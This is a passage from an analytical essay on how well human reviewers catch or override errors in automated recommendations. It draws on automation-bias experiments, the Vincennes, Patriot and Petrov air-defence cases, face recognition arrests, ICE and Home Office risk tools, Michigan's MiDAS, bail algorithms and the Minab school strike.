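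This is fairly good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the public, but the difference in the estimates remained after adjusting for practice scores. It is less clear that West Point's training caused the difference, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy differ from other students in many ways.

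Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably include people who already agreed with the AI, so they are not strong evidence of algorithm aversion. The study counts a rejection whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch, but someone whose first answer was right had no reason to switch. The number of trials supports this reading. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which should give about 524 trials. The analysis has 516, so it is very unlikely to have excluded the cases in which cadet and AI agreed.

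The experiment has other limits as an imitation of target approval. It could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The participants were cadets, not serving officers, and no commander was waiting for a strike. The advice was right only about half the time, so ignoring it did no harm on average, but ignoring a system that is right 90% of the time would. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that deciding first is known to reduce over-reliance. An approver usually sees the nomination first, so error rates in real targeting may be higher than the cadets' low rate.

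People deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024). The researchers showed participants eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

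When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. Accuracy in those trials fell from about 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the trials in which the robot disagreed. The gap probably arises partly because the cadets could look again at the aircraft, while the drone participants had only their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. The laboratory participants who gave way had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm. In medicine, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people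 defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify.

Participants in the drone experiments were also less willing to change a judgement from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. This suggests that even simulated killing made some of them hesitate. But these experiments, like the West Point survey, do not measure principled refusal.

### Advice from language models

Current AI systems can also argue for their answers in fluent prose. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan in 2025, tested whether training protects people from persuasive errors. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experimenters inserted serious mistakes into some of the advice offered to half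 of the physicians.

The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice, the physician Patel reports in his newsletter. Only three of the six cases contained errors, and if the whole loss came from those cases, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 23 points on each. Everyone had access to the model, so the trial measures the harm from its errors, not whether physicians would do better without it. About 70% of the participants chose to consult it, which suggests that making advice optional gives limited protection.

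Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot prepared assessments of patients before they saw a specialist. If the physicians had copied the assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of physicians without the chatbot. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians could question and examine the patient themselves, which gave them evidence beyond the chatbot's text. An approver looking at a target on a screen usually has no independent source of evidence.

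### Whether explanations help

Explanations meant to help reviewers catch the software's errors can make a wrong answer more convincing. A large 2025 experiment, summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), found that explanations from language models increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contained visible inconsistencies. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch.

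Step-by-step reasoning can improve people's decisions without making them better at rejecting errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The other two formats brought smaller gains that could have been chance.

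Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but their figures only weakly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 31% with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists with the ranked list matched the model's wrong first choice in 80% of such cases. Step-by-step reasoning may have worked mainly by making correct advice easier to accept. This could still save patients, but for an approver it would lower the false refusal rate without raising the catch rate.

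Showing reviewers the evidence without the machine's verdict looks more promising. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged claims with help from an AI assistant. Displays that included the AI's judgement tended to help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing only the search results and the evidence the AI had gathered helped when its judgement was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The AI had low confidence in these cases, so the result may not hold for nominations that the software presents as near certain.

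*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern when people saw a model's top two answers. Their accuracy rose well above the unassisted level on questions the model had got right, but not significantly on questions it had got wrong. But people working alone got only 19% of that second group right, so there were few correct answers for the model's suggestions to displace.

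### The evidence for algorithm aversion

The main objection to the idea that people simply defer to machines is that they also reject good advice, sometimes with disastrous results. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner before shooting it down in 1988. Even if the researchers' 45% figure for cadets is inflated, other experiments point to the same problem.

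In a 2024 trial with 50 American physicians, those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Access to the model therefore helped the physicians very little, even though it performed better than they did. They may have distrusted the model or asked it poor questions, and the scores are consistent with either explanation. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* also found that people using an automated aid fell well short of the best possible combination of its judgements and their own.

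The same people can show both deference and aversion during the same task. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated facial recognition system. It improved their performance, but they never did as well as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even when it erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly unaided.

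The task in the experiment is close to that of a detective checking a facial recognition match before an arrest. The participants were bad at telling when the machine was wrong, so urging them to be more sceptical would probably have made them reject more of its correct matches as well as more of its errors.

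## What operators did in three air-defence emergencies

Researchers studying automation bias can plant an error in an experiment and count how many people catch it. A real emergency happens only once, but inquiries can sometimes recover what was on the screens. Three air-defence cases are well known: an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile batteries destroyed two allied jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a Soviet officer disbelieved a missile warning in 1983. All three cases are about catching errors, and nobody in them had to refuse an order they thought was wrong.

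### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military jets. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the flight almost from takeoff. Its recordings, analysed in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor at up to about 385 knots. The aircraft answered the ship's electronic identification queries with a code that any aircraft can use. These data fitted an airliner, but Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so a person had to draw that conclusion. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless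 describe the crew as rejecting the system's correct identification.

The crew concluded that Flight 655 was an F-14 fighter. The identification supervisor had briefly picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still querying the area around the airfield after the airliner had left. He had also checked the commercial flight timetable, but the airliner was 27 minutes late. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the plane had not answered repeated radio warnings.

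Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. He told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. They agreed, though they had no time to verify what he told them. At 20 miles he held fire, because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he expected from an attacker. One officer saw the plane's altitude rising, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

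In the last half-minute, a petty officer reported that the plane was descending. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. Rogers then turned the firing key.

The large screen in front of Rogers could not show altitude, and he relied on what people told him, so he did not see good data and overrule it. The investigation concluded that he might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. It found no negligence, and the Pentagon withdrew the one administrative censure that Central Command had reported. No one faced discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

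The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The timeline supports Crowe's view, because the altitude reports were correct until about 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key, and by then the crew had been calling the plane an F-14 for more than three minutes.

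Nobody has fully explained the false report. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort the evidence to fit the attack they expect. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts more weight on information overload and poor displays. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare successive readings in their heads.

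Another theory is that the crew looked up the wrong plane. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number then went to an American military jet more than 100 miles away. The investigation ruled out a mix-up over the data link between ships, but its timeline partly supports the theory. One operator on Vincennes called up the military jet's data for five seconds, when that jet was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the system showed it at about 380.

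### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war, 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot system in Kuwait wrongly classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the missile symbol coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's identification transponder had also failed, apparently without its crew knowing, so it did not answer the battery's query.

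The Patriot crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American investigation found they had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

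Commanders then tried to add a human check. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires unless someone stops it. Units stayed in that mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so they fired once the launchers were ready. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

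There was no ballistic missile. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, attributes the false track to radar interference and thinks the interceptors found the jet while searching for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says two batteries had reported the incoming missile, which must have made it seem more credible. But *Machine Failing* says such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft. The second report may therefore have come from the same fault rather than independently confirming the first.

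An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire because of a wrong classification, but the director apparently did not know, or had forgotten, that his order would fire a missile. More scepticism about the track might have helped him, but he also needed a control that made clear what he was approving.

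Hawley traces both losses to the Army's pride in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, which turned into "unwarranted trust" in its automatic mode. The Army then cut training and used less experienced crews, and instructors emphasised rote drills. Hawley had warned about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in being right. But a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It added that the identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries could not see enough of what other air-defence systems detected.

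The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a rare fault could make false alarms outnumber real missiles. If one sortie in 1,000 created a false missile track, for example, crews would see 41 false tracks and nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every track would be wrong 82% of the time. At one in 10,000, there would be about four false tracks, and the same crew would be wrong about 31% of the time. The true rate is not public, but telling crews to trust the system makes sense only if that rate is very low.

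After the second loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Had the rule been in place earlier, it would have stopped both friendly-fire shots, but probably many justified ones too. After the change, Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

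### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at the Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. He had less than five minutes to judge whether the attack was real, and he decided that it was not.

Physics Today gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. He thought the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was weak at first, because radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. The small number of missiles was stronger evidence. If a five-missile attack is very unlikely, an alarm showing five missiles is probably false even when the satellites are usually right. But this reasoning depended on a guess about American plans. Peace Magazine's *Colonel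 Petrov's Good Judgment* describes his decision as largely a guess and quotes him as saying that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut.

Petrov controlled only his own assessment of the warning. He could not launch a missile or keep the warning from his superiors, because an alert had already gone automatically to the headquarters of the general staff. He was more of an adviser than an approver, since there is no sign that anyone needed his consent to retaliate. It is not known what the general staff would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

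Petrov had little to gain by doubting the alarm. According to a press article held by the National Security Archive, he told the BBC that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and that software meant to filter out such reflections had failed. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed the faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

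Most of this comes from Petrov's own interviews. The Russian government had neither confirmed nor denied the story when Peace Magazine published it. The Vincennes case is a reason to treat even sincere memories of this kind with caution. The Pentagon first announced that the airliner had been diving outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation later found that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor.

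### Why the outcomes differed

Petrov and the Vincennes crew both used their own judgement. Petrov compared an alarm with his idea of how a war would begin, and the crew compared an unknown aircraft with their idea of how Iran would attack. Only Petrov's idea fitted the facts, which is partly why he succeeded. Telling crews to trust the data might have saved Flight 655, but similar advice contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

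| Decision | Time available | Reasons for doubt within reach | Feared cost of wrongly holding fire or dismissing the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Altitude read-outs; an officer's suggestion of an airliner | An attack on the ship |
| Tornado | About 1 minute | Very few, with poor communications and missing codes | An attack on the battery |
| F/A-18 | Not public, but short | Disputed between Hawley and the Army board | A ballistic missile getting through |
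| Petrov | Less than 5 minutes | Only five missiles; known flaws in the system | Lost minutes of warning of a nuclear attack |

The time available only partly explains what the operators did. Rogers had almost as long as Petrov, but he spent much of it fighting gunboats and believed the plane would soon be close enough to attack. The missile crew that shot down the Tornado thought waiting would probably get them killed. Petrov could call the alarm false and expect radar to show within minutes whether he was right, and his superiors could overrule him. A missile crew that fires has only seconds to change its mind.

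USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from Vincennes, provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Sides tracked the same airliner, and her captain judged that it was no threat. According to the Department of Defense investigation, two of his crew took it for an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims and said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The aircraft's path helped the captain stay calm, because it was crossing ahead of Sides, not flying towards her. The two captains therefore differed in the danger they faced as well as in their judgement. The investigation's timeline records no message telling Vincennes that the plane was harmless.

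These cases cannot show how often operators catch errors. They are famous because people died or because a nuclear war might have started, and nobody collects the many uneventful decisions in the same way. Patriot crews also correctly trusted the software when they fired at nine real missiles. Other crews saw false tracks and wondered whether they were real, according to a reporter's account in the AI Incident Database. There is no public count of how many they correctly ignored. Knowledge, time and role also varied together across the cases, so nobody can separate their effects.

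The Vincennes crew reported a descent that was not in the Aegis data. This one case is enough to show that adding people to a decision can create errors as well as catch them.

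## Human review in policing, courts and immigration

Human approval has a better chance of working in policing, courts and immigration than in war, because reviewers often have hours or days for each case and a court can release a prisoner, whereas a missile strike is irreversible. Police forces, courts and immigration agencies also act on a machine's advice every day, and some of them record how often people refuse it, while air-defence emergencies are rare.

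### Face recognition and arrests

In a facial recognition search, a detective uploads a still from a security camera. Software compares the face with a database, often of mug shots, and returns the most similar faces. The detective decides whether to act on a match, but many police policies treat a match as only a lead and require other evidence before an arrest.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated whether officers do this. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that led to arrests. Only 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. In 15 of those 23, police arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policy. The figure counts departments rather than cases, so it doesn't give an override rate.

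Miami's police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database. Most searches therefore didn't lead to an arrest, but the figures don't separate cases in which a detective rejected a candidate from those in which the software found nobody plausible.

Sometimes police look for a second piece of evidence, but it repeats the software's mistake. Detectives near St. Louis used facial recognition to search for a man whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face, and picked Christopher Gatlin from the results. They then showed photographs to the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man, but changed his mind after a detective prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor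 while on release. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2024 after a judge threw out the identification.

Even a properly run line-up is weak support for a face match. The software has already searched for people who resemble the offender, so a witness may well pick the same lookalike, as the psychologist Gary Wells told the Washington Post. The St. Louis database holds more than 250,000 mug shots. If one person in 100,000 looks enough like the offender to fool both the software and a witness, the database will contain two or three such people, even if the offender isn't in it. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as DNA or a phone's location, doesn't have this problem. But police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

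Checking facial recognition matches more carefully would not prevent every wrongful arrest. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's security video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. It showed him cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud. Experts could have compared the faces and approved his arrest, but checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

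A judge who signs a warrant also approves the arrest, but may not know how police got the suspect's name. In their complaint against Gatlin, police wrote only that he "has been identified". Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for her arrest. She is now suing for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). She alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

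Courts have begun to enforce the requirement for other evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge also declined to shield the detective from liability at this stage. The case comes from Florence, where the Washington Post had found four arrests based on uncorroborated face recognition matches. The local prosecutor had defended officers' right to use common sense. One of the four suspects pleaded guilty, so police who rely on a match alone do not always arrest the wrong person.

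A rule that requires officers to corroborate a match must also define corroboration. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, blames a wrongful arrest in the state on Maryland's failure to specify what officers must do after a match. Detroit was more specific when it settled with Robert Williams, whom a trained examiner had wrongly picked from hundreds of possible matches. Its officers must now collect independent evidence before they seek a warrant.

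By June 2026, the press had linked more than a dozen wrongful arrests to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). That is a small number for a tool that thousands of departments may use, but police seldom disclose when they have used it, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the known cases.

### Detention scores in the United States

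Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, has left better records. In 2012 its parent department adopted software called the Risk Classification Assessment, which was meant to reduce detention by reserving it for people who were dangerous or likely to flee (Koulish and Evans 2022). The software scores both risks and recommends what to do. An officer can accept or depart from the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Officers and supervisors must type in an explanation when they disagree, according to *The Human Factor*, a study of these decisions.

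*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that officers overrode well over half of the software's recommendations to release someone and almost none of its recommendations to detain. An overall override rate would hide this difference. Suppose the software recommends release in 100 cases and detention in 900, and officers override 60 of the release recommendations and none of the detention recommendations. The overall override rate is 6%, but every override puts someone in detention.

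On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the software's option to recommend release. After that, it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, and it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers could still release people, but the share they released fell from about 10% to about 5%. Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after the change, so a gradual hardening of policy under the new Trump administration would not explain the sudden drop.

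Why officers went along is less clear. They may have trusted the software or understood the change as an instruction from their managers. Supervisors became more likely to overturn the releases that officers did order, which fits the second explanation. Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain why they were almost never willing to override a recommendation to detain. *The Human Factor* also found that rates of disagreement moved with the electoral cycle, which suggests that officers were not only correcting the software's mistakes.

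A falling override rate can also mean that the agency changed the software to suit its reviewers. ICE officers overrode nearly 22% of the software's decisions in its first year. Vice reports that the rate fell to 7.6% after ICE altered the algorithm in 2014. The drop therefore isn't evidence that officers had become more deferential.

More recent figures come from the department's inspector general, whose 2024 report HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises. Over two years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the software had recommended detaining, or about 3.5%. This limits how good the officers' catch rate can have been. For an error rate e, a catch rate h and a false refusal rate f, the override rate r is

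r = e × h + (1 − e) × f, so h can be no higher than r / e

If 10% of the detention recommendations were wrong, officers caught at most 35% of the errors, even if every release was justified. If 20% were wrong, they caught at most about 17%. A low override rate can therefore prove that a veto is weak, if someone knows roughly how often the recommendations are wrong.

The inspector general worried about the opposite failure. Of the people released against the software's advice, 328 had been rated a high risk to public safety. In a sample of 266 such releases, 71% lacked a sufficient written justification. Those releases may still have been right. The sample included no detentions, so it doesn't show whether officers justified detentions any better. In the 2023 fiscal year, ICE also detained about a third of people without running the assessment. The New York and Newark offices completed every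 required assessment, while Houston completed 31%.

### Newer tools at ICE

ICE now also uses software to decide whom to stop and where to look. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that officers point at a person's face to learn their identity and immigration status. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The officer decides whether to accept the app's answer, and can check it against the person's documents.

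ICE has told lawmakers that its facial recognition app's answer is "definitive". Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cites the congressman Bennie Thompson, who says ICE officials told him that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app contradicts it. This removes the officer's best reason for rejecting a match. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, from an official's testimony, that the app gave two different names for the same detained woman in Oregon, and that both were wrong. If an officer had scanned her only once, the app would not have shown the contradiction.

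The rule is ICE's choice. Customs and Border Protection, which built Mobile Fortify, does not treat a match as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem, according to a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025). Officers using the same software can therefore have a usable veto in one agency and almost none in another.

Palantir, which also builds Maven, makes ELITE, a tool that maps people whom ICE might deport. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* describes how an officer can open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for their address. ICE uses the map to choose neighbourhoods to raid. The address data come partly from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, according to Fortune (2026).

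The score measures whether someone lives at an address, so a score of 95 is no evidence that ICE may lawfully deport them. An officer in a hurry could easily mistake a high score for such evidence. ICE has not published how often officers reject ELITE's leads, and immigration lawyers are suing for training materials and other records on Palantir's tools, 404 Media reports.

### Accepting and rejecting at the Home Office

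Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to personal records and recommends what immigration staff should consider doing next. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting one. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on papers the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that caseworkers must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Asking for reasons is sensible because it can help the Home Office find faulty rules. But if a rejection takes five minutes longer than an acceptance, a caseworker who rejects 20 recommendations in a day spends an hour and 40 minutes more on them than a colleague who accepts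 all 20.

The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It adds that accepting a recommendation triggers no action until someone enters it in a separate casework system. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepted this description. But the ICO, which regulates data protection and freedom of information, was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents, and it relied on user guides and did not measure what caseworkers do.

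The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about how much depends on the tool. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, which summarises a formal complaint from August 2025, says that IPIC's recommendations inform decisions on detention and removal. Both could be true, because choosing whose case to pursue affects who is detained.

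The same complaint covers a second tool, which helps decide how long migrants on bail must wear GPS ankle tags. Reviewers can accept or reject its recommendation on whether someone keeps the tag. But the tool also calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time before the tag can come off, and Privacy International found no meaningful human review of that score. A reviewer who rejects a recommendation may therefore still have to work within a limit set by the software.

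The available papers give no rejection rate for IPIC. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still described IPIC as opaque in October 2026. The unequal effort is good evidence that the design favours acceptance, but it doesn't show how many bad recommendations are accepted as a result.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan removed human review from many of its decisions about unemployment fraud. In 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that checked benefit claims against employers' records. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply in time, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

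The state later reviewed the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Of about 40,000 that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. Employees had been involved in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong.

Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Suppose they were alike, so that 850 of every 1,000 accusations reaching an employee were false. To bring the error rate down to 44%, employees would have had to stop about 730 of the 850 false accusations while passing all 150 sound ones. That is a catch rate of 86%, far higher than reviewers achieved in most automation-bias experiments. The state would still have wrongly accused about 120 people for every 150 it accused correctly. Restoring the human check would not have made MiDAS acceptable unless the state also fixed the rule that treated silence as evidence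 of fraud.

### Judges and risk scores

Unlike ICE officers, judges answer to no supervisor in an individual case and often disagree with the software. A bail algorithm uses facts such as a defendant's age and criminal record to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judge sees the result and decides whether to release the defendant before trial. In Virginia, a similar score identifies non-violent offenders whom a judge could divert from prison. The table uses the rates Hausman gives for ICE and for two studies of judges.

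| Reviewer | Lenient advice overridden | Harsh advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |
| Judges in a bail study | 12% | Over half |
| Judges in Virginia | 57% | 27% |

The bail judges overrode the software mostly to release people, while the Virginia judges were more likely to reject lenient advice than harsh advice. No general rule about deference to machines would predict all three rows. What reviewers already wanted and who could overrule them seem to matter at least as much as the software.

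Reviewers can override an algorithm often and still make worse decisions than it would. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved alone. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so a human veto can improve decisions.

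Measuring this is difficult because a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have returned to court. The researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges help show what would have happened to similar people detained by strict ones. Military approvers face the same problem, since nobody can be sure what a target would have done if spared, but armed forces do not assign targets to approvers at random.

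Some overrides that look like mistakes may be deliberate. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that the Virginia judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Youth raises the risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to offend again and still think that prison would be unjust. Such an override comes close to principled refusal, but a study that judged overrides only by reoffending would count it as an error.

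## What evidence the approver can see: the Minab school strike

Someone approving an air strike usually has only the target's file and whatever colleagues can find out in time, whereas an immigration officer who doubts a face match can ask for a passport, and a judge can question the defendant. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 156 people. American records still listed the building as a naval facility. Evidence that it had become a school had been available for years, some of it on the open internet, but was missing from the database American staff used to develop targets.

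### What lies beneath a target entry

The approver usually sees a target as a short entry with a location, a label, and perhaps a confidence score and a suggested weapon. Each item summarizes older material that the approver may not be able to open.

| On the screen | What it rests on | A mistake the entry can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates from a sensor or an analyst | The object has moved, or the coordinates belong to the building next door |
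| Label, such as "naval facility" | Dated photographs and reports, and someone's reading of them | The building has changed use since the last photograph |
| Confidence score | How closely an image resembles the software's training examples | The object is a truck, as labelled, but the people in it are farmers |
| Suggested weapon | Assumptions about the building and who is nearby | Staff assumed a barracks and never counted children |

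Objections can be harder still to find, because an analyst who disagreed with the label may have written the note in a different program.

When the target is a building, the most useful information missing from the approver's screen is often the date of the evidence. Suppose 1% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. A list of 1,000 buildings based on three-month-old photographs would then have two or three wrong entries. With seven-year-old photographs it would have about 68, and with 20-year-old ones about 180. Without dates, an approver can't tell which entries rest on old photographs. Seeing the dates wouldn't reveal which buildings have changed, but the approver would know which entries to send back for a new photograph.

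### How a target gets onto Maven's screen

Maven refers to both the computer-vision algorithms that search drone video and satellite images and the Maven Smart System, the software staff use to view the results and plan strikes. Google worked on the Pentagon's project until 2018, when it pulled out after protests and Palantir stepped in, as Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars.

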